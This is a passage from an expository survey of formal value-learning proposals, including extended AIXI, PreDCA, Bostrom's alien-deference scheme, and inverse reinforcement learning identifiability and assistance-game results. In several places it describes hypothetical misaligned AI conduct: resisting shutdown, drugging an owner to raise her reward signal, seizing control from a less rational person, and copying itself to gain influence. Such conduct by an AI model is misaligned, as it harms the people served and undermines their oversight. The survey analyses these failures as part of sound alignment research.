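The model needs the supposed histories because people act on what they themselves have seen. If a robot watches a boy move his mother's keys while she is out, it should predict that she will look for them in the old place. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that the learner can't guess another agent's history exactly.

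With N = 0, only q<sub>env</sub> is left. Since q<sub>env</sub> can be any program, the learner is then plain AIXI, so this layout still lets it model anything AIXI can.

The layout is meant to make some models shorter. Suppose the robot has watched a woman for 1,000 mornings, and each morning she did one of eight things. A plain list of what she did takes 3 bits a morning, or 3,000 bits. A model in which she wants a quick hot breakfast and does whatever gets her one might take 600 bits to write down, plus an average of 0.4 bits a morning to correct its mistakes, for a total of 1,000 bits. Each extra bit halves a model's weight, so the model with an agent in it outweighs the list by a factor of 2<sup>2000</sup>.

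Attributing a goal to her shortens the description of her behavior only if she adapts to circumstances. If she makes coffee every morning whatever happens, "makes coffee" is the shortest description, and a goal adds nothing. The goal starts to shorten the description when the machine breaks and she walks to the café. Potapov and Rodionov used a small simulation to check whether this reduction in length is large enough to reveal a second agent.

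AIXI would also favour the model with the woman's goal in it, because it prefers short programs. But each of its programs has to contain a definition of an agent, while the new layout supplies one in advance, which makes models with agents even shorter and easier to find. Potapov and Rodionov call this built-in readiness the *ethical bias*. The name overstates its connection to ethics, since the same bias would help a poker program or a confidence trickster. The layout also gives the designer a label that AIXI's programs lack, so the designer can write a rule about "the values of agent 1" before anyone knows who agent 1 will be.

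### From knowing values to acting on them

Splitting the world model into agents doesn't make AIXI act on their values, because the quantity V that it maximises still includes only its own rewards. If it learns that its owner hates being woken at night, it will use this only to predict when she will try to switch it off.

Potapov and Rodionov say that AIXI needs mechanisms for adopting the values it reconstructs, but they don't write one into the equations. In their simulation, the learner adds its estimate of the other agent's values to its own bodily reward. An obvious general version, which is not in their paper, would be

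$$V=V_{\text{own}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,V^{(i)}$$

where V<sup>(i)</sup> is how well things go by agent i's values, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the learner gives them. Writing it out shows how much the theory leaves open.

It is unclear what V<sup>(i)</sup> should contain. To simplify the analysis, Potapov and Rodionov suppose that the other agents have the same form as AIXI, which makes V<sup>(i)</sup> the total reward that agent i receives. A learner that adopted this literally would want its owner's reward signal to be high, and drugging her might be the easiest way to raise it. This would repeat the problem of the seized reward channel, but with the owner's channel. To avoid it, the learner would have to adopt the values that she attaches to states of the world, just as the infant attaches its own values to generalised states in the first half of the theory.

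It also matters whose beliefs the learner uses. Suppose the owner reaches for a glass of water that the robot knows is contaminated. Drinking it is a good idea according to her beliefs, but if the robot combines her values with its own beliefs, it should stop her. Potapov and Rodionov write that a universally empathic agent would accept other agents' values and try to take "corresponding actions", which could mean acting on either the owner's beliefs or the robot's.

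They note that the other agents may also be trying to adopt values. If two people are choosing a restaurant and each wants only what the other wants, they have no basis for choosing. Someone in the group needs values that came from elsewhere, and in this theory the mature agents have them.

### Agents that model each other

Supposing that the other agents are AIXIs causes a problem of its own, because AIXI's hypotheses don't include any AIXIs.

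A learner of this type is certain to end up predicting well if it gave the true world some positive weight at the start. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. Even if the weight was only one in a million, the learner's total log loss over its whole life will be at most about 20 bits higher than if it had known the truth all along. If the weight was zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. AIXI's candidate worlds are ones that programs can generate, and no program can generate the behaviour of AIXI, which is uncomputable. A world with a second AIXI in it therefore has a weight of zero. AIXI might still predict that world tolerably well, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

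Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work, because each addition may make another one necessary. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with two players who are each unsure of the other's strategy. If player 2 starts to consider player 1's actual strategy, player 2's best strategy may change to one that player 1 never considered. Adding that strategy to player 1's hypotheses may then change player 1's best strategy, and so on. The set of hypotheses therefore has to contain, from the start, the best strategies of agents who reason with that same set.

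Fallenstein and colleagues found such a set in 2015 using a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that can answer programs' questions, including ones that no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program in question may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids a paradox. For example, a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

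If an AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to this oracle, they can include other AIXIs of the same kind. Later work showed that an ordinary program can approximate some of these oracles. The program's answers eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have.

Reflective oracles have a defect related to Wyeth and Hutter's question about missing probability. When a program may run forever without producing an output, the oracle must arbitrarily assign the leftover probability to 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an alternative exists, which they call the *reflective universal inductor*. This predictor averages over a large class of programs, all of which can query its forecasts, and it leaves the missing probability out of the average. Unlike reflective oracles, it requires all agents that use it to start from the same prior beliefs, and each agent can plan only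 a limited number of steps ahead.

The other change in their framework is that an agent predicts its own actions as part of the universe. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program can describe both. The agent therefore expects similar agents to behave similarly, and treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its opponent will choose as it does, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The agent therefore cooperates, whereas in classical game theory defecting is the rational choice even against an exact copy.

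The agent cooperates here without adopting anyone else's values, since it still cares only about its own reward. If it puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating 1.5. A person who thinks very differently from the agent could therefore expect little cooperation from it on these grounds.

For Potapov and Rodionov's infant, the results repair only the part of the theory about inference, and only for idealised teachers. The guarantee covers predictions of behaviour, but several sets of values may predict the same behaviour. The problem of including other agents in the world model is serious if the mature agent is itself an ideal machine like the infant, but it may hardly arise with human teachers. If a program could in principle simulate a human brain, AIXI's ordinary hypotheses already include worlds with people in them. Potapov and Rodionov set the problem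 aside on similar grounds, saying that a resolution would have to consider embodied agents with limited resources.

### Who counts as mature?

The equations have no term for whether an agent is mature. Potapov and Rodionov assume, at least to begin with, that the other agents have perfect value systems. The learner tests only whether treating something as an agent shortens the model, so it would count a burglar as an agent as readily as a nurse. It might also count things that nobody would call agents. For example, light travelling from air into water takes the quickest route, and a physicist can describe its path compactly as if it were trying to save time.

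Potapov and Rodionov see the difficulty, and end their paper by asking what should mark something as an agent, how to combine the values of several agents, and whether the whole universe can be efficiently described as an agent. If it can, a universally empathic agent will adopt the universe's values, and they don't know what those would be or whether pursuing them is safe.

A learner therefore needs a further reason to follow one agent and ignore another. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, looks for it in the AI's origins. Gabriel Leuenberger bases it on similarity between minds, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superior intelligence.

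### PreDCA: agents that could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's protocol is called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). A *precursor* is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently, such as the person who pressed the start button. Soto (2022) points out in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the definition also includes that person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.

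To find precursors, the AI first has to find agents. It holds hypotheses about the physical world and also about what every program would output. To test whether a program is running somewhere, it asks whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. It then asks how well the program serves some goal. The blogger carado gives the formula in *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy:

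$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\bigl[\,U(\pi)\ge U(G)\,\bigr]$$

G is the possible agent, U is a candidate utility function, and π is a policy drawn at random. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G under U, then g is 10. The AI scores how agent-like G is by subtracting K(U), the length of U in bits, from g. Without the subtraction, even a table would score highly, because it perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table.

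The AI can use the same score to compare rival accounts of what somebody wants. Soto imagines Alice taking an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose the basket holds 16 kinds of produce in equal amounts, and four of them are red. The utility function "exactly these four, in this order" fits perfectly, and a random policy matches it once in 16<sup>4</sup> tries, so g is 16. But listing the items might take 20 bits, which makes the score 16 − 20 = −4. A random policy satisfies "red things" more often, once in 4<sup>4</sup> tries, so g is only 8. If "red things" takes 4 bits to write, its score is 8 − 4 = +4. The AI then considers "red things" 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, times as probable as the exact list.

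Classification narrows the precursors down to the user. The AI can require that the user's choices affect it very directly, like those of someone at the keyboard, and that g lies in the human range. These requirements should exclude the cat and the aliens, as well as any being that simulates everything the AI sees. Some short programs describe a world with such a simulator. If the AI believed one of these programs, the simulator would be a precursor, and the AI might end up serving it.

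In the last step, the AI adopts the user's utility function, or a combination of several users' functions, as its own. It infers these functions only from what the users did before it existed, so it can't gain anything by changing what they want, and there is no reward channel to seize. Hibbard's mature agent has a similar protection.

Soto also published a critique, and Kosoy replied. One objection is that the test for running programs may detect programs that aren't running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in some theory and another searches for a proof that there is none. Only one of them can succeed, so if just one is running, changing the output of the other would still seem to change the world, and the AI might conclude that both are running. Soto worried that the AI might detect people who aren't there in the same way. Kosoy answered that a person produces a great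 many outputs, and that a computer whose output only determines whether somebody would scream doesn't contain the rest of them. Soto accepted this.

Soto and Kosoy did not settle the question of the simulators. Soto doubted that any procedure could exclude them from such a large space of hypotheses. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI observes, including the user's responses to it, and so has to contain the user, in just as close contact with the AI. Kosoy also pointed to cryptography, where a protocol can resist every possible attack as long as its assumptions hold. But cryptographers have worked out those assumptions in detail, while Kosoy still hoped to turn the argument into a theorem. Kosoy also conceded that a simulation might contain a version of the user too coarse to register as an agent.

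Soto was also concerned that the AI would lock in the values of a few people at one moment, but Kosoy does not consider this a meaningful worry. As Soto understands Kosoy's position, the goal is to satisfy present preferences, which can include a wish for humanity to flourish and to go on deciding for itself. That is reasonable if the AI infers the users' values correctly. If it makes a mistake, the users may have trouble correcting it. Kosoy acknowledges that an AI confident of its conclusions will defer to the users only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

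PreDCA gives a clear answer to the question of whose values to adopt, which Potapov and Rodionov leave open, but whether someone is a precursor doesn't depend on whether their values are good. For example, a burglar who steals the computer and switches on the AI is as much a precursor as the AI's designer.

### Leuenberger: minds that are easy to describe from one's own

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, does not select agents at all. In this theory, called *universal algorithmic ethics*, every mind counts, and the weight depends on how much information it takes to get from one mind to another. A *mind-state* is a snapshot of a brain, detailed enough to include how much pleasure or suffering is in it. An agent in mind-state a should give mind-state b a weight of roughly

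$$w(b\mid a)\approx 2^{-K(b\mid a)}$$

up to a constant factor, where K(b | a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces b from a. If a woman's own mind tomorrow takes 30 bits to specify, given her mind today, and her neighbour's takes 33, then her neighbour's pleasure tomorrow should count one eighth as much to her as her own.

These numbers are far smaller than the petabytes a brain stores. Leuenberger's explanation is that the shortest description of a real person's mind consists of the laws of physics, which generate the whole history of the universe, plus directions for finding that brain in it, rather than a list of the mind's contents. The descriptions of two minds in the same universe share the physics and differ only in the directions.

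Leuenberger uses the weights to address the old question of whether it is more rational to be an egoist or a utilitarian. The answer depends on the average weight that agents should give to other people's later mind-states, divided by the weight they should give to their own. Egoism is more rational if this ratio is near 0, and utilitarianism is more rational if it is near 1. Leuenberger does not estimate the ratio, and nobody can compute the weights exactly.

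The argument is meant to persuade an agent that cares only about its own expected utility, but it depends heavily on how that utility is defined. Leuenberger supposes that a random program prints a long sequence of mind-states, and defines an agent's expected utility as a weighted sum over the entire sequence. The mind-states need not belong to the same person, so an egoist can reply that "my utility" never included other people's pleasure.

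Even if the argument works, it leads an agent to care about how others feel, which may differ from what they value. A runner in the last miles of a marathon is suffering but wants to go on. An agent that adopted her values would hand her water, while one that added up pleasure and pain moment by moment might have a reason to stop her.

Under these weights, artificial minds would also count for almost nothing in human decisions if their hardware made them much harder to locate in the physical world. Leuenberger concludes that engineers could deliberately build such hardware and freely exploit the minds on it, but should give artificial minds appropriate rights until they have built it and calculated the resulting weights. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) goes on to argue that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than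 the brain itself. A machine reasoning in the same way would have to calculate the weight of human minds from its own position, and might find that they count for very little.

Leuenberger says that the theory is not a tool for building safe AI, and refers readers who want one to Potapov and Rodionov. But Leuenberger also raises an objection to compassionate machines. An agent built to share the feelings that others *seem* to have would switch on a device that made it believe everyone feels wonderful while making everyone miserable. Potapov replied on a mailing list in January 2017 that this might not apply to the infant agent. The infant tries to recover the true state of the world, so it won't value the result if it knows that the device produces a delusion.

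The reply holds only if the agent has a generalised state for "deluded". Whether a covered camera fools the agent depends on the same condition. Potapov admitted that the framework left such questions unresolved. Other researchers had shown no interest in it, and Potapov had lost interest in developing it and in AI safety generally. Potapov still considered the framework more natural than trying to make an agent ethical before it knows anything about the world.

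### Bostrom: superintelligences elsewhere

Most proposals have an AI take guidance from sources on Earth. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that an AI could instead defer to superintelligences that other civilisations may have built elsewhere in the universe or beyond it. He would prefer an AI that carried out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but he considers that far beyond what anyone can program. He offers deference as a last resort if time runs out, a long shot that may still be better than an AI that fills the galaxy with paperclips.

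In one version, the AI searches its world model for alien superintelligences and predicts what they would reply if they received a message describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It then runs that program. An alien AI that cared about its creators might send a program that finds out what humans want and does it, or one that serves the alien AI's own interests.

The AI would have to infer the aliens' values from general knowledge about how civilisations and their machines develop, without observing the aliens or any other agent. It would need an agent detector, as Potapov and Rodionov's infant does, and would have to apply it to beings it has only predicted.

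Superior intelligence doesn't make an agent benevolent, so Bostrom adds filters on which superintelligences the AI listens to. It might listen only to those that began as something like a simulated brain, if those seem likelier to have humane values, or to those whose makers had a promising history. Filtering for "an AI with human-friendly values" would be better, but anyone who could program that filter would have little need for the alien superintelligences. A filter has to be simple enough to write down and still be informative about values, and Bostrom doesn't claim to have found one that is both.

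Another version uses trade instead of deference. The designers give the AI a *porous value*, a wish that takes few resources to satisfy in any one place but that the AI can't satisfy everywhere by itself. Bostrom's example is a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, that the AI wants as many alien superintelligences as possible to make. The parties never communicate, but each predicts what the other would do, and alien AIs make the cookie in return for some influence over what the AI does at home.

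Bostrom's arithmetic shows why a little influence might be enough. Suppose a failed AI controls 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies and wants paperclips, but its utility rises by up to 10 per cent with the fraction of alien AIs that make the cookie. Persuading another 1 per cent of them is then worth a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10<sup>8</sup>. (Bostrom puts this at 10<sup>9</sup>, but his formula gives a tenth of that.) If the aliens capture 1 per cent of the gain, 1 per cent of them have any friendly values, and those values carry 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions, then about 100 galaxies go to human interests. None do if no alien AIs exist or if they can't guess what the cookie is. The percentages are illustrative.

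### Combining the values of several agents

A learner that has settled which agents to follow still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Adding up their values, as in the formula with the weights w<sub>i</sub>, requires a common scale, and behaviour doesn't provide one. Suppose Anna wants the heating at 18 degrees, which the learner describes as a reward of 1, and Ben wants it at 22. The learner can describe Ben's preference as a reward of 1 or 10 for 22 degrees. Both predict the same behaviour from Ben, but if the weights are equal, a reward of 10 makes the learner choose 22 degrees.

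One could rescale everybody's values so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, but then a person with mild preferences gets as much influence as a person in agony. Hibbard's mature agent relies on ratings of this kind. Kosoy mentions normalising the inferred utility functions in some way. Kosoy also mentions a vote on what the AI should do, in which each hypothesis about the world gets votes in proportion to its probability. Voting on rankings needs no common scale, but it discards information about how strongly people feel. Bostrom would keep the alien advisers in separate compartments and let them negotiate a joint program.

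Any rule that gives each agent a share also rewards whoever can produce more agents. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could copy itself many times to increase its say, and suggests counting only superintelligences that arose independently of any other. Potapov and Rodionov's infant has the same weakness. A company could run a million copies of a program that wants people to buy the company's products, and each copy could count as an agent. The infant could also exploit the rule itself by creating many simple agents that are very easy to please.

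PreDCA avoids this problem by fixing the list of agents before the AI starts. Potapov and Rodionov rejected this kind of cut-off, so their learner has to add a newborn child to the list but exclude the millionth copy of a sales program, and it can't distinguish the two by description length.

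## Proofs about what behaviour cannot reveal

Potapov and Rodionov want their learner to infer what people value by watching them and finding the shortest model that fits. Even after the learner has watched someone for years, many reward functions will still fit that person's behaviour. Some differ only in scale, which is harmless. Others fit only because the learner has seen the person in too few situations, and more observation can rule them out. But no amount of observation can determine how good the person is at getting what they want, and this also leaves the reward function ambiguous.

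### Ambiguity that is harmless or curable

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which behaviour is best. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The scale doesn't matter when a machine serves one person, but it does when the machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, as in the example of Anna, Ben and the heating.

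Watching someone in a single situation leaves a more serious gap in what an observer can learn about their preferences. If Ruth takes tea from a table that also has coffee and water, she presumably likes tea best, but coffee could be a close second or no better than water. Say that tea is worth 1 to her and water 0. An experimenter could measure the value of coffee by offering her a choice between coffee and a gamble that gives tea with probability 1/2 and water otherwise. If she takes the coffee, it is worth at least 1/2, and the next gamble can offer tea with probability 3/4. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine the value of coffee to within a thousandth.

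Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to design the environments in which it watches an agent can recover the reward function up to scale, using only a logarithmic number of environments. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time is close to the best strategy. Both results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

### A person who always takes tea

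Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To give the observer every advantage, they suppose it already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

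Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always outputs the same policy. If that policy is Ruth's, then any reward function, however absurd, fits everything she does when paired with this planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, so an observer has to know something about the planner first.

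Suppose that Ruth always takes tea when she could have coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Ruth takes | What a robot serving this reward should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: picks tea regardless of reward | Anything | Anything | Tea | Unknown |

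Observing Ruth in new situations doesn't help to choose between them. If the tea runs out and she walks to the shop in the rain for more, her behaviour fits a capable planner for whom tea is worth the walk. It fits the perverse planner equally well, because with every reward reversed, the walk leads to the lowest total. Asking her doesn't help either, since what she says is also part of her policy. A perverse planner that deprives Ruth of coffee would also have her say she prefers tea.

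This matters once a robot acts on what it has inferred. The *regret* of a robot's policy σ is the reward that it loses compared with the best possible policy for the true reward function R:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)=V^{*}_{R}-V^{\sigma}_{R}$$

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about faulty reward signals carries over to this case, with an unknown planner in place of the faulty signal. For every policy σ,

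$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\sigma',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R)$$

Suppose that the robot brings Ruth one drink and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when one drink is worth 1 and the robot brings the other, worth −1. A robot that always brings tea risks a regret of 2, because the perverse account may be true. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected reward in that case is 0, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, however long the robot has watched Ruth.

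Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Ruth's behaviour is the "is", and her reward function, which specifies what the robot ought to bring about, is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since what Ruth wants is also a fact about her, and her brain may contain evidence of it.

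An appendix to their paper explores this possibility. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his confidence means he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which motive she has. A program that wants the money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while one that wants to flatter Bob would estimate it from his manner and call if it is below one half. But this method requires variable names that accurately describe what the variables represent, which a brain doesn't have.

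### Why simpler explanations are no better

Theorems of this type usually stop being a problem once the observer prefers simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate a perverse planner, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in AIXI.

Suppose that a sensible account of Ruth, with her real likes and real weaknesses, takes 1,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, so describing the policy can't take many more than 1,000 bits. Given the policy, a few more bits (say 20) are enough to build any of these degenerate accounts:

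- a planner that always outputs Ruth's policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else.

The same construction works from any account that fits, including the shortest one, so the degenerate accounts are always among the shortest.

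Degenerate accounts may be much shorter than the sensible account. If Ruth's policy has a direct description of 900 bits, a degenerate account takes about 920. If that is 80 bits shorter than the sensible account, it is 2<sup>80</sup> times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account will be longer, mainly because it must describe in great detail how far people's choices depart from what they want, but they don't prove it. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

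The degenerate accounts predict Ruth perfectly but are useless to a robot meant to help her. The second account gives her a reward of 1 at every step whatever happens to her, so nothing the robot brings her can make her better off. If the robot took her place and used this account, it would copy her exactly, including her mistakes.

The sensible account can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and changing the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid. The behaviour stays the same, and the description is about as long. A small difference in length can still make one account much more probable. If the reversal adds 5 bits, the sensible account is 32 times as probable as its opposite. But the size and even the direction of this gap depend on the programming language used to measure length, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Someone could design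 a language in which the sensible account is just the digit 0. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either, at least if planners can read the reward function's source code.

The extended AIXI relies on this kind of simplicity to model the people around it. A model in which Ruth dreads a hot breakfast and reliably chooses what she dreads is nearly as short as one in which she wants it. Potapov and Rodionov avoid the problem only by assuming that other agents have the same form as AIXI. This makes the planner a perfect maximiser, and any remaining ambiguity is harmless or can be resolved. But people often plan badly, and the learner would then infer, for example, that a man who keeps missing his train enjoys missing it. The learner can't confirm by observation that people plan well.

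Kosoy's PreDCA makes a milder assumption of the same kind. It favours utility functions under which the agent does much better than a random policy, so a reversed utility function scores close to zero.

### Assumptions that people share

People often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and weren't learned from observation. One might be that people usually like what they go out of their way to get, which alone would rule out the perverse planner. Another might be that someone who complains about a choice probably regrets it. A designer could build such assumptions into a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann left the search for a minimal set to later work.

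Even with the right assumptions, adopting Ruth's values could go wrong. Suppose her decisions earn her 60 per cent of the reward she could have, and a robot deciding for her would earn her 95 per cent. A robot that only maximises her reward will take control away from her, or alter her so that she chooses as it would. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot has this incentive whenever the person it serves is less than fully rational, and that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

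### Assistance games

*Assistance games* are models like the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, in which the robot is designed to pursue the human's reward and only has to infer what that reward is. The human has a reason to help the robot infer it.

One of their examples shows how this changes the human's behaviour. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. Suppose θ is 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that started out thinking all values of θ equally likely would conclude that she prefers paperclips, guess that θ is about 0.75, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the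 hint will make 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes she acts as if she were alone, so a robot using it would miss the hint.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly that assumption can go wrong. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and two blocks already form a small tower. The human wants one of two shapes. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the "tall" one needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the wide shape has probability b, and the human places a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape must do this, whereas someone working alone on the tall shape would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises to

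$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b started at 0.2, it has risen only to 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. The human would have done no better by placing a block on top herself, because that move fits only the tall shape. Whenever b starts below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

The robot does better if it expects the human to choose her moves partly as signals. Someone who wants the tall shape can signal this unmistakably by placing her block on top, without hindering her goal. If she places it at the side instead, the robot can infer that she wants the wide shape, and its probability for that shape goes to 1 after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in any game where each goal has its own signalling moves, signalling doesn't hinder the goal, and the human is almost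 perfectly rational.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study games in which the human's goals can change from round to round. They give efficient learning methods for the human and the assistant that together earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, the human has to follow a method designed to fit the assistant's, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a learner that only watches people does not.

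None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. To learn from a move, the robot must assume how likely the human would be to make it under each possible reward function, which is an assumption about the planner. Assistance games assume that people act well as partners instead of that they act well alone. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the 2016 version uses a single environment, so ambiguity from seeing too few situations also remains.

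In practice, a good enough model of the planner may come from data. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible structures the player wanted. A simulated player working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the two completed 80 per cent, and the player needed 158 actions. Human players needed fewer actions with the assistant too, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

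The assistant relied on a model that predicts a player's next move from the state of the game and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an accurate model of this kind essential. In a building game, researchers can tell players what to build and record how they do it, but they can't assign someone a set of values and watch how she pursues them.

There may also be no single reward function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. A machine that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result. Someone choosing between two options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and a machine that assumes she can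 always rank them will wrongly infer that she is irrational. This matters because, in their version of the assistance game, a robot always remains under the supervision of a fully rational human. It remains under the supervision of a human with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

### How wrong can the model of behaviour be?

Any model of how people turn wants into actions will be somewhat wrong. The simplest assumes that they always act optimally. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that better actions are more likely:

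$$P(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the value of action a in state s if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better action. If tea has a value of 1, coffee has a value of 0 and β is 1, she chooses tea about 73 per cent of the time.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors each model of behaviour can tolerate. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour can be misled by any departure from it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find a reward function with the correct optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. But it is guaranteed to rank all the other policies correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of β. This ranking matters when a robot can't carry out the best policy and must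 use another.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for every standard model, even a tiny mistake about how the world responds to actions or about the *discount rate* can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. The discount rate is the factor by which the person reduces rewards for each step of delay.

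To see how, add two terms to Ruth's rewards: 900 for entering the kitchen and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.90, the terms cancel, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes this rate can't tell whether her rewards include them. With a rate of 0.89, a visit to the kitchen is worth 900 − 890 = 10, compared with 1 for tea. A learner that is wrong about the rate by only 0.01 could therefore settle on a reward function that makes visiting the kitchen her main goal.

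Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, someone who values tea 0.001 more than coffee takes it 50.025 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.975 per cent of the time. A slight error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. In this example the mistake does little harm, because the person hardly cares which drink she gets.

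These theorems show that accuracy isn't guaranteed, but not that large errors are common. A learner could exclude reward functions with huge rewards and penalties that cancel out, but its designers would have to be sure that the true one wasn't among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work and aims to establish how accurate a model of behaviour has to be before one can trust the inferred rewards.

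### Is a roughly right copy enough?

Errors in inference are hard to avoid, so a machine is likely to adopt a slightly wrong version of human values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model what happens when the machine optimises the world for that version. They assume that training guarantees that the machine's value function is close to the human one in some specified sense. The machine then shifts probability towards the states it values most, and does so more strongly as its power grows. They call its value function *catastrophic* if expected human value always falls to the lowest possible level as power increases without limit.

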